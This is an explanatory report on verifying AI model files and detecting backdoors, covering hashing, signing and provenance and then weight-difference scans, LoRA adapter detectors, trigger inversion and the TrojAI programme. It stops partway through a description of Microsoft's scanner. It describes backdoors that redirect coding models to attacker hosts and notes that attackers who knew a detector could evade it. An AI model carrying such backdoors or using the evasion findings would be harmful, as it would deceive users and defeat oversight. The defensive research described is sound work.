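SHA-256, a common method for computing a file's hash, or fingerprint, always produces 256 bits, whether the file is a 16-gigabyte checkpoint or a one-line note. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

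A user checking a file still has to get the correct hash from somewhere. If a hub displays it beside the checkpoint, an intruder who replaces the checkpoint may be able to replace the hash too. Nesbitt (2026) also points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a matching hash shows only that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded the hash, and they may already have been wrong at that point.

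A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. The publisher has a secret private key and a linked public key that anyone may have. A signing program uses the private key and the hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. An intruder without the private key can replace the file but cannot sign the replacement in the publisher's name.

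A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. A signed manifest lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends this over signing each file separately, which would leave users to collect and check many signatures. For extremely large models, the manifest can hold hashes of parts of files, so that a computer can hash many parts at once.

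If a publisher's private key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign anything as the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys by giving the publisher a short-lived certificate after a login. It also records the signing in a public log. Someone who takes over the publisher's account may still be able to sign as the publisher.

### Checking a model from publisher to memory

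The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works with any type of model file. With CoSAI's advice on checking added, the process runs as follows:

1. The publisher's signing program hashes every file in the model and writes the manifest.
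2. The program signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
3. The user downloads both and decides whose signature to accept, for example that of one named company.
4. A verification program checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from that company.
5. The program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, verification fails.
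6. The user's own rules apply to whatever else the publisher has signed or supplied. A company might refuse all pickle files, for example, even when the signature is valid.
7. The serving software loads the weights into memory.

CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it, since someone could change the file while it sits on disk.

The third step is easy to neglect. In an OpenSSF podcast (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, noted that several Hugging Face accounts offer versions of Meta's Llama models. Only one is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to prove that a familiar name is not enough. Any of these accounts could sign an upload with a valid signature, and only users who required Meta's signature would reject the malicious versions.

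A hub's "signed" badge may not mean that the model's original developer signed it. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, where users check signatures with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature therefore shows that NVIDIA published this copy. Anyone who wants evidence that the weights match Meta's release has to trust NVIDIA on that point or look for a signature from Meta.

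### One tampered file, two results

The toy neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.5 can stand for a whole model. Suppose that someone changes the second weight to −0.9, either on the hub after the publisher has signed the file or inside the publisher's company beforehand. The user receives exactly the same file both times:

| | Weight changed after signing | Weight changed before signing |
|---|---|---|
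| Second weight when the publisher signs | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Second weight in the user's copy | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Signature on the manifest | Valid | Valid |
| Hash of the user's copy | Differs from the manifest | Matches the manifest |
| Verification | Fails | Passes |

Two identical model files behave the same way, yet one can fail a signature check while the other passes. A signature shows who vouched for the file and whether it has changed since, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves safely.

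Signing is useful against an intruder who replaces a checkpoint on a hub or server, and against an uploader who pretends to be a well-known developer. It does not detect poisoned training data, because the poison has already affected the weights by the time anyone signs them. It also cannot expose a malicious fine-tune that its maker signs under their own name.

Whether signing catches an insider's tampering depends on when the model is signed. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so a model that someone altered between training and signing would still have a valid signature. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. On the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a checkpoint. The training then restarted from the damaged weights, and the finished model was less accurate. Signing only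 the finished model would not have revealed the tampering, but the training software could have caught it by signing each checkpoint when saving it and verifying the signature before restarting.

Signing has the advantage of working without anyone understanding the weights. Google (2025) argues for it partly on the ground that models are "an uninspectable collection of weights", but that is too pessimistic, because Zeng and colleagues' detector flagged most of their tampered checkpoints.

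### Fine-tunes, quantised copies and the declared base

Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical, so a legitimate fine-tune or quantised copy fails a comparison with the original just as a tampered copy does.

Suppose a publisher quantises the toy neuron to the nearest multiple of 0.125. The weights 0.8 and −0.5 become 0.75 and −0.5. If an attacker first changes the second weight to −0.9, the result is 0.75 and −0.875. Neither pair matches the original file, and comparing their hashes can't show which copy was only rounded and which was also altered.

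A declared base model allows a better comparison. If the publisher names the exact original and the rounding method, another person can verify the original's signature, repeat the rounding and expect 0.75 and −0.5. A copy with −0.875 would not match. The same approach works on a real model if the quantisation software gives the same result every time and the publisher discloses the software's settings.

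Repeating a fine-tune is much harder because it requires the training data and a lot of computing power, and small differences between machines can change the final weights. But a reviewer can still compare the fine-tune with its declared base. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs do this, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the kind of backdoor they describe changes a few weights by a lot. If the fine-tune comes as an adapter, a user can verify the base separately and concentrate on the small added file.

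CoSAI wants each person who fine-tunes or quantises a model to sign the new version, so that the signatures form a chain back to the original. Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, also covers signatures for both full-precision and quantised weights, but it has not been adopted as a standard. A chain of signatures identifies who was responsible at each stage, but any of those people could have passed on a backdoor without knowing it.

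### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a file. For a model, it might name the base model, the training data and the process that turned them into the new weights. Publishers can also sign other claims, such as a benchmark score. A signature lets users detect whether someone else has altered a claim, but it does not show that the claim is true. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whose claims to believe, and they trust a publisher less if one of its claims turns out to be false.

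An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, is an inventory of what went into a model or AI system, such as datasets, base models, software and licences. Software can act on it automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that blocked a correctly signed model from running because its AI-BOM listed the wrong kind of licence. A company could write a similar rule to block models whose AI-BOM lists no base model.

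These inventories are most useful once somebody has found a problem. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete records can list the models trained on it. OpenSSF plans to do this with GUAC, a tool that links records from many sources and could also generate AI-BOMs automatically. Most models do not yet have the records this requires. Maruseac described signed provenance for every dataset and model as an ideal that might be a few years away.

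CoSAI says a model's manifest could use SPDX, an international standard for software inventories, or C2PA, a standard best known for recording where images and videos came from. It cites Project Atlas, from Intel's research labs, in connection with C2PA. But CoSAI recommends OMS for signing models, because the other formats do more than the task requires.

### Valid records for malicious software

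The Miasma attack on ordinary software in June 2026 showed the limits of provenance. Attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The packages stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. Microsoft (2026) analysed the attack and confirmed that the packages carried authentic provenance signatures. The attackers had published them through Red Hat's own automated release system.

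Red Hat confirmed in *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) that someone had used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised code, though its analysis was still preliminary when it updated the bulletin on 3 June. The provenance records correctly identified the system that had produced the packages, but could not show that an intruder had controlled what it produced.

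Provenance records can still give some protection after someone has tampered with the source code, because they can also name the exact version of the code and the automated procedure that built the package. The security company Securonix (2026) concluded that they give none, but it also reports that the intruder added a new procedure, so a user who accepted only packages from Red Hat's usual one might have refused the intruder's packages. This stricter rule would not have been enough the following month, when an attacker with access to the code of AsyncAPI, another software project, published four malicious packages through the project's normal release procedure, again with valid attestations (Prabhu, 2026).

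Even so, the records can help investigators after an attack. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came through the project's own release system and had valid attestations. The attacker uploaded later ones with a stolen access token, and these had no attestations. Investigators could therefore tell the two groups apart and work out how the attacker had published each.

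None of these attacks involved tampered weights, but a training system has the same weakness. An intruder who took over an account with permission to start training jobs could add poisoned examples, and the system would then accurately record that it had trained the model.

### Who signs models today

Model-signing tools are fairly new, and few publishers are known to use them. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). It published the OMS format in June, and version 1.1 of the software, which added support for physical security keys, followed around October.

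NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. Progress at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described a prototype there that signed models automatically on upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. In the July 2026 podcast, Maruseac described the same process and said that OpenSSF had been working with Kaggle on it, but did not say how many models had been signed. Maruseac did not name Hugging Face among the adopters.

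Maruseac said that hubs and model-loading software still needed to adopt signing. PyTorch, for instance, could one day block a model whose signature fails verification, which would protect people who never check signatures themselves.

The format also has to change, because an OMS file can currently hold only one kind of signed statement. A model that has gone through many stages could need dozens of files. OpenSSF wants version 2 to put all the statements in one file. Its first idea was to put each signed statement on its own line, but an attacker or publisher could then delete a line, such as an unfavourable test result, without invalidating the others.

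### Checks on the running model

A signature check covers only the file, so an attacker may still change the weights in memory afterwards. The serving software can hash the copy in memory at intervals, but a change could cause harm and be undone between two checks. Some software converts weights to another precision as it loads them, so the copy in memory no longer matches the signed manifest. The software would then need to record a new hash immediately after loading and assume that the weights were still intact at that point.

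An intruder who controls the serving software can make it report that every check succeeded. Hardware attestation addresses this. A processor that supports it measures the software that starts on it, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with a key the software cannot read. Someone on another machine can then verify the signature and compare the measurement with that of an approved program.

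One proposed use is to control who can run a model. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes Weight Custody Manifests, which attach conditions to confidential weights. A customer's machine gets access to the weights only after it proves it is running an approved serving program, and a change to that program can lead to a refusal. The technology is at an early stage. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not attestations from real chips.

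That scheme is mainly meant to prevent theft, but attestation can also help verify integrity. If the approved program verifies the model's signature before loading it, proof that this program is running is also evidence that it checked the signature. This would be especially useful to customers of a hosted service, who cannot inspect the provider's files. Sharif gives the example of a provider that quietly substitutes a less capable model, and proposes signing each output along with a record of the model that produced it.

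A measurement taken at start-up cannot rule out later changes to the weights. Some processors also make such changes harder by isolating a program's memory from other software. A chip that verified the weights each time it read them, as SILK proposes, would protect them further. But if someone put a backdoor in the weights before the publisher signed them, even this chip would accept them.

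## Looking for tampering in the weights themselves

To find a backdoor in a model with a valid signature, a defender has to examine the model itself. Static inspection means examining the weights without running the model on any input. The weights that produce the hidden behaviour are in the file even if the trigger never comes up. Static inspection also lets the defender avoid running a model they don't trust.

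Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so researchers look for statistical traces of tampering. This is much easier when they have a reference model, a trusted version to compare with the suspect one.

### Subtracting the reference model

The weight difference is the suspect model's weights minus those of the reference model:

ΔW = W − W_ref

For the toy neuron, the reference weights are 0.8 and −0.5 and the tampered weights are 0.8 and −0.9, so ΔW is 0 for the first weight and −0.4 for the second. The subtraction shows which weight changed and by how much, whereas a hash would show only that something had changed.

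It also helps distinguish the two quantised copies of the neuron, which comparing hashes could not do. The differences from the reference are −0.05 and 0 for the honest copy, and −0.05 and −0.375 for the tampered one. Rounding to multiples of 0.125 can't move a weight by more than 0.0625, so something else must have caused the difference of −0.375.

A fine-tune is harder to judge because legitimate training may change every weight. If an attacker planted a backdoor through the training data, its effects on the weights are mixed with those of the ordinary examples. The size of ΔW then shows where training changed the model but not what the model learned. If the publisher names the wrong base model, ΔW will also include changes unrelated to the fine-tune.

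### Scoring the difference against the vocabulary

To find out what a fine-tune learned, researchers translate ΔW into tokens (words or parts of words). A model's vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more, and the model represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers.

One approach looks for tokens that the fine-tune taught the model to notice, which may include the trigger. If xₖ is the vector for token k as it arrives at some layer, the score is

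score(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

Each token's score is calculated by multiplying its vector by the layer's weight difference and measuring the length of the result. A high score means the fine-tune strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

The other approach looks for tokens that the fine-tune taught the model to write, which may include part of the payload. A common way to do this is to break ΔW into simple parts, by a method called singular value decomposition:

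ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ. When the layer's input matches v, the changed weights push the model's internal state in direction u. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final internal state with a stored output vector for every token. An analyst can compare u with the same vectors and list the tokens that match it best.

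### Why the scores need a clean baseline

Raw scores are misleading because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found that their raw token scores had a correlation of 0.78. The scores therefore mostly reflected the base model.

The remedy is to compare each token's score with the scores that the same token gets in clean fine-tunes:

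z = (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the clean scores usually vary. A z of 5 means that the score is five standard deviations above the clean average. The toy neuron's weight difference, 0 and −0.4, shows why this matters. Suppose there are three tokens with two-number vectors, and that a defender has already measured their scores in several clean fine-tunes:

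| Token | Vector | Raw score | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1.0, 0) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −1.0 |
| server | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| invoice | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.2 |

A defender would investigate the token "invoice", which has the highest standardised score because it scores far higher here than it usually does in clean fine-tunes. "Server" has the highest raw score, but it scores almost as highly in clean fine-tunes.

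Khilar tried both scores on three backdoored models and found the trigger in all three with the standardised score, but in none with the raw score. The defender needs at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, plus one more as the reference, but no examples of backdoored models. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model.

### Finding the trigger

Khilar's method examines the early layers, where a model first processes each token. It gets the tokens' vectors by running the trusted base model, which takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000. It never runs the suspect model. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing the triggers for the main test.

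The test covered 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. To succeed, the method had to rank one of the trigger's own tokens first among all the candidates, and it did so for all 14. The training data also contained harmless decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special.

One token is rarely the whole trigger, but knowing it narrows an auditor's search. Guessing a phrase of several tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is hopeless, but testing phrases that contain the known token may be feasible.

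However, attackers who knew how the method worked reduced its success rate to zero, in some tests without weakening the backdoor at all.

The weights that reveal a trigger also aren't necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but its trigger still ranked first. The score is evidence of what the model was trained on, but a defender can't rely on it to show which weights to repair or whether the backdoor still works.

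A version of the method that detects backdoors without identifying the trigger wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms. A company that receives a model from a stranger will rarely know its training settings, so the clean baseline may not match them.

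All the backdoors in the main test made a model agree with a user's wrong answer on one artificial task, and the models had fewer than 500 million weights. It is unclear how well the method would work on the far larger models that run agents. Khilar quotes the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

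### Checking a fine-tune against its purpose

Even a perfect list of what a fine-tune changed would not show whether the changes were malicious. For example, a company might ask a contractor to make a coding model send requests to a new internal web address, while a backdoor might send the same requests to an attacker. The two fine-tunes could change the weights in similar ways, so the reviewer has to know what the company asked for.

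*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a way to review a fine-tuned model for backdoors. A script subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and writes a one-page summary of the tokens most affected. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra in the main tests, then reads the summary, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It flags anything relevant to security that the description does not cover.

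The main backdoor made a small coding model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to the wrong host (the computer named in a web address). Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes (85%) and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes (2.2%). Bulut had set the rules and success criteria before building the test models.

The page lists which tokens the fine-tune makes more likely at particular points in the code. In one backdoored model, a row showed that the fine-tune had made a different ending to a host's name more likely than the one the code would normally use. The row's standardised score was 9.9, but the highest score in each clean fine-tune ranged from 5.8 to 14.2, so no cut-off on the score alone would have separated this model from the clean ones. The evidence of tampering was the token that had become more likely and its position in the code.

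Two further tests showed that Astra was using this evidence. In the first, Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, and Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. It still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted instead. In the second, the description allowed the redirect, and Astra flagged only one model.

However, the summary accounts for most of this result. A simple script that looked for new words in host names and paths also caught 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Bulut found no statistically significant advantage for the language model.

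The method worked best on the kind of backdoor for which Bulut had designed the page:

| Hidden change | Fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| Main redirect | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to another destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra web request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |

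An attacker chooses the payload, so the later rows matter more than the first. Astra also flagged fewer models when less of the training data was poisoned, falling from 15 of 16 when 22% of the examples were poisoned to 11 of 16 at 4%. In a small repeat with a one-billion-weight model, it flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against attackers who knew about it.

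### A cheap comparison of outputs

Bulut also compared the outputs of the base model and the fine-tune by running both on the six example tasks with their correct answers. None of this text contained the trigger. A script listed the next tokens to which the fine-tune gave at least twice the probability that the base model did, and Astra reviewed the list. The comparison took only twelve passes through the models.

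| | Weight summary | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Chance could explain the gap for full fine-tunes but not the gap for adapters. The adapters changed only the model's attention matrices, which control how it combines information from different parts of a text. The more informative half of the weight summary covers a different component, so it was empty for these adapters. A differently designed summary might have done better.

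Comparing probabilities can reveal a backdoor even without the trigger, because training rarely confines a new behaviour completely to its trigger. The backdoored model still wrote the correct host in ordinary answers, but the wrong one had become more likely than before. Ordinary testing would miss this shift because it checks only the model's answers.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, saw the same effect in a model with 4 billion weights. The backdoored model brought up whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its answers to ordinary prompts. Yet even on ordinary text, a whale word ranked first among the tokens that the fine-tune had made more likely.

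Their study compared weight, activation and output differences on the same set of backdoors. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs. The best weight method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. It improved on earlier methods by estimating how the later layers would transform each direction in ΔW before it reached the output. For the whale backdoor, this moved the highest-ranked whale-related word from 28th place to first.

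To compute these rankings, the researchers had to know which word to look for. An auditor would have only the list, so the rankings are not detection rates. Some of the backdoors were designed to evade particular methods, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion the team tried.

Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that many detection studies lack. For each backdoor, they trained a clean model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One of their methods, which searched for triggers, ranked the trigger just as highly in the clean models, so it had detected an unusual phrase in the training data rather than a backdoor. Similarly, for an adapter that switched off a model's refusals, words such as "sorry" ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored version. An auditor who finds a suspicious token therefore still has to check whether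 the token changes what the model does.

### Scanning adapters

An adapter seems ideal for static inspection because it is already a weight difference, so the defender has nothing to subtract. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is BA, the product of two thin matrices. Because the matrices are thin, ΔW is limited to a few directions, 16 for example, and its structure is quick to compute.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, suspected that a backdoor would concentrate the change in one direction, because "when the trigger appears, give this output" is a simple rule. One of their measures is the share of the total strength that belongs to the strongest direction:

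E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

If an adapter has four directions with strengths 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then E, the strongest direction's share of the total, is 6/8, or 0.75. If the strengths are 2.5, 2, 2 and 1.5, E is 2.5/8, or about 0.31. The detector computes E and four other measures for each of four attention matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple statistical model then learns which combinations are typical of backdoors.

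The detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, but the test was limited. For each base model, the detector first had to learn from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones. The attackers in the study also did not try to avoid detection. Even for clean adapters of this kind, the actual false-positive rate could still be almost 6%, given no false alarms in only 50 cases.

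Another adapter study found that good results on a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, scored adapters with a single measure of how unevenly they change different parts of the model. The measure's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for a base model with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 for one with 7 billion. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the measure more than the amount of poison did.

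The larger model's test included only four clean adapters, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the cut-off between clean and poisoned adapters also failed to transfer on the same base model when only the adapter's size changed. A cut-off set for adapters with 16 directions missed every poisoned adapter with 8 and flagged every clean one with 32. The adapter's settings file normally gives its size, so a defender could set a separate cut-off for each size, but would need to collect more clean and poisoned examples.

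Lelle's behavioural detector runs an adapter on prompts with various phrases added, and the same cut-off worked across model sizes. The detector caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

A hub could combine the two approaches by using a scan of the weights, which takes little compute, to choose which models to run. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage scanner. According to Bulut, it first scores the directions in each adapter against the vocabulary, then searches for a trigger only in the flagged models. Such a scanner depends heavily on its first stage, because the second never checks a backdoored model that the first fails to flag.

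### Inspection without a reference model

Sometimes the inspector has no trusted version of the model to subtract. The developer may not have published the base model, or the tampering may have happened before the first release. The inspector then has to look for weights that seem abnormal compared with the rest of the model or with other models.

Zeng and colleagues asked two leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to look for tampering in model weights. Each examined 114 checkpoints that the team had edited and 103 unedited public ones, with up to two hours per checkpoint. Neither had a reference model or a hint about where to look, but both could also run the checkpoints, so the test was not purely static.

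| Verdict | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited checkpoints called tampered | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| Edited checkpoints called clean | 0% | 41.2% |
| Clean checkpoints called tampered | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Clean checkpoints called clean | 0% | 93.2% |

The remaining cases ended without a verdict. For Astra, these included 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints, so a company that required its approval would almost never deploy a model. Opus gave clear answers but approved 47 tampered models. Neither could serve as the only check before deployment. When either one flagged a checkpoint as tampered, it was usually right, but more than half of the checkpoints in this collection had been edited.

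The researchers then turned what the AI models had looked for into a fixed test, and added checks based on their knowledge of the attack. The detector examines every neuron in one part of the last layer. It looks for weights that are unusually large or small for that layer, and for neurons whose output points strongly towards particular tokens. No single feature was accurate enough. The one that caught the most edits caught 85.7% of them, but wrongly flagged 32.3% of clean checkpoints. All five together caught 91.4% of edits and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean checkpoints, the rates mentioned earlier.

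These percentages come from 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints. The detector correctly flagged 32 of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of the clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The detector was also trained on other checkpoints with the same kind of edit in the same three base models. A backdoor from poisoned training data might not leave oversized neurons in the last layer, and the study did not test the detector on such backdoors.

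*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines signs of tampering in the weights with tests of the running model. It can use a reference model but does not require one. On the 22 checkpoints used during its development, it labelled 4 of the 5 backdoored models and none of the 17 clean ones "backdoored". It labelled all the others "suspicious", including the fifth backdoored model, so it did not clear any checkpoint. The "backdoored" label could help an investigator decide what to examine first, but the "suspicious" label does not distinguish a missed backdoor from a clean model.

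### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which a large share of the models are tampered. On a public hub the share is probably far smaller, though nobody knows what it is, so most alarms there could be false. If p is the share of tampered models, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

chance that a flag is right = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

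Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered. With the rates of the trained detector from Zeng and colleagues, the calculation is

(0.914 × 0.001) / (0.914 × 0.001 + 0.097 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009

Only about 0.9% of the flags would be right.

The next table applies the same formula to this detector and to Bulut's weight summary, which had a lower false-positive rate. The figures rest on the optimistic assumption that each would do as well in use as it did in its own test.

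| Share of models tampered | Flags right, Zeng and colleagues' trained detector | Flags right, Bulut's weight summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 81% |

When tampering is rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few backdoors. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with. If the trained detector caught every tampered checkpoint but still wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones, about 1.0% of its flags would be correct, up from 0.9%. At its current catch rate, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Showing that it had reached that rate would take a test on roughly 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Bulut's study had by far the most clean models of those described here. It used 960 of them to measure false positives, and Astra flagged 12.

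A detector can still be useful if a flag leads to another check before any accusation. Suppose a second test catches 85% of tampered models, wrongly flags 2% of clean ones and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both tests flag a model, the chance that it is tampered rises from 0.9% to about 29%. The gain would be smaller if both tests used similar features of the weights, because they would probably make many of the same mistakes. A weight scan might therefore be better paired with an output comparison than with a second weight scan.

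The table's bottom row better fits an investigator who already has grounds for suspicion, such as an unexplained command run by an agent or a checkpoint's failed signature check. In such a case, even the trained detector's flag would be right about half the time, if the tampering was of a kind it could recognise.

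## Looking for tampering by running the model

Behavioural inspection means running the suspect model and examining its outputs or internal activity. When it succeeds, the defender sees the hidden behaviour and may also learn the trigger, whereas a scan of the weights may flag a checkpoint without revealing what the model would do. The main difficulty is finding an input that sets the behaviour off.

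### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of test inputs. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Trigger appears in | Chance of missing it in 1,000 tests | Chance of missing it in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
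| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs, a tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. For a trigger that appears in one input in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests. This gives a 95% chance of finding the backdoor only if the backdoor works every time and the tester recognises the payload. If the backdoor works on only half of the inputs with the trigger, the tester needs twice as many tests.

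Attackers can also choose a phrase that nobody would type by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different three-token phrases. A billion random guesses would have less than a 0.001% chance of finding a particular one.

The trading firm Jane Street made this problem into a public puzzle by training backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. One entrant, zxsimon, reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that having an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts was among the approaches that did not work well.

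### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. Instead of guessing, the defender uses the result of each attempt to decide what to try next.

The method began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. If a small patch is enough for one class while all the others need large changes, the patch may be a trigger. The search is practical because there are few classes to check and a program can adjust each pixel slightly and measure whether the model gets closer to choosing the target class.

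Language models lack both advantages. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a program cannot adjust a phrase gradually. The defender also usually doesn't know the payload, which could be almost any text.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of trigger inversion came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

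TrojAI ran as a series of competitions. In each round, research teams received example models, built a detector, and submitted it as a sealed software package to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST ran the package without network access on models the teams had never seen, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand or adjust a detector to suit them. Most of the detection studies described so far lack this protection because the same researchers built both the backdoors and the detector.

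During the programme, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They ranged from tiny networks to language models with nine billion weights, and their tasks included recognising images, answering questions, playing simple games and spotting malicious PDF files.

Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets, but Khilar pointed out that it did much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

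Neither approach transferred well between kinds of model. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt a technique to a new kind of model. A company therefore cannot assume that a detector with a good record on one kind of model will work on another.

The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as that cows always appear on grass, and anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". Detectors also kept flagging models that were just bad at their task, so NIST had to make its test models as accurate as possible. An input that makes a model misbehave is therefore evidence of a flaw, but showing that someone planted the flaw takes further evidence.

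The report calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. But the programme's three language-model rounds contained only 194 models, about 1% of the total. Less than two weeks later, a study from Microsoft showed that the report's verdict was too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase.

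### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal likely triggers itself. Their scanner needs the model's files but no reference model, no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. It has four steps:

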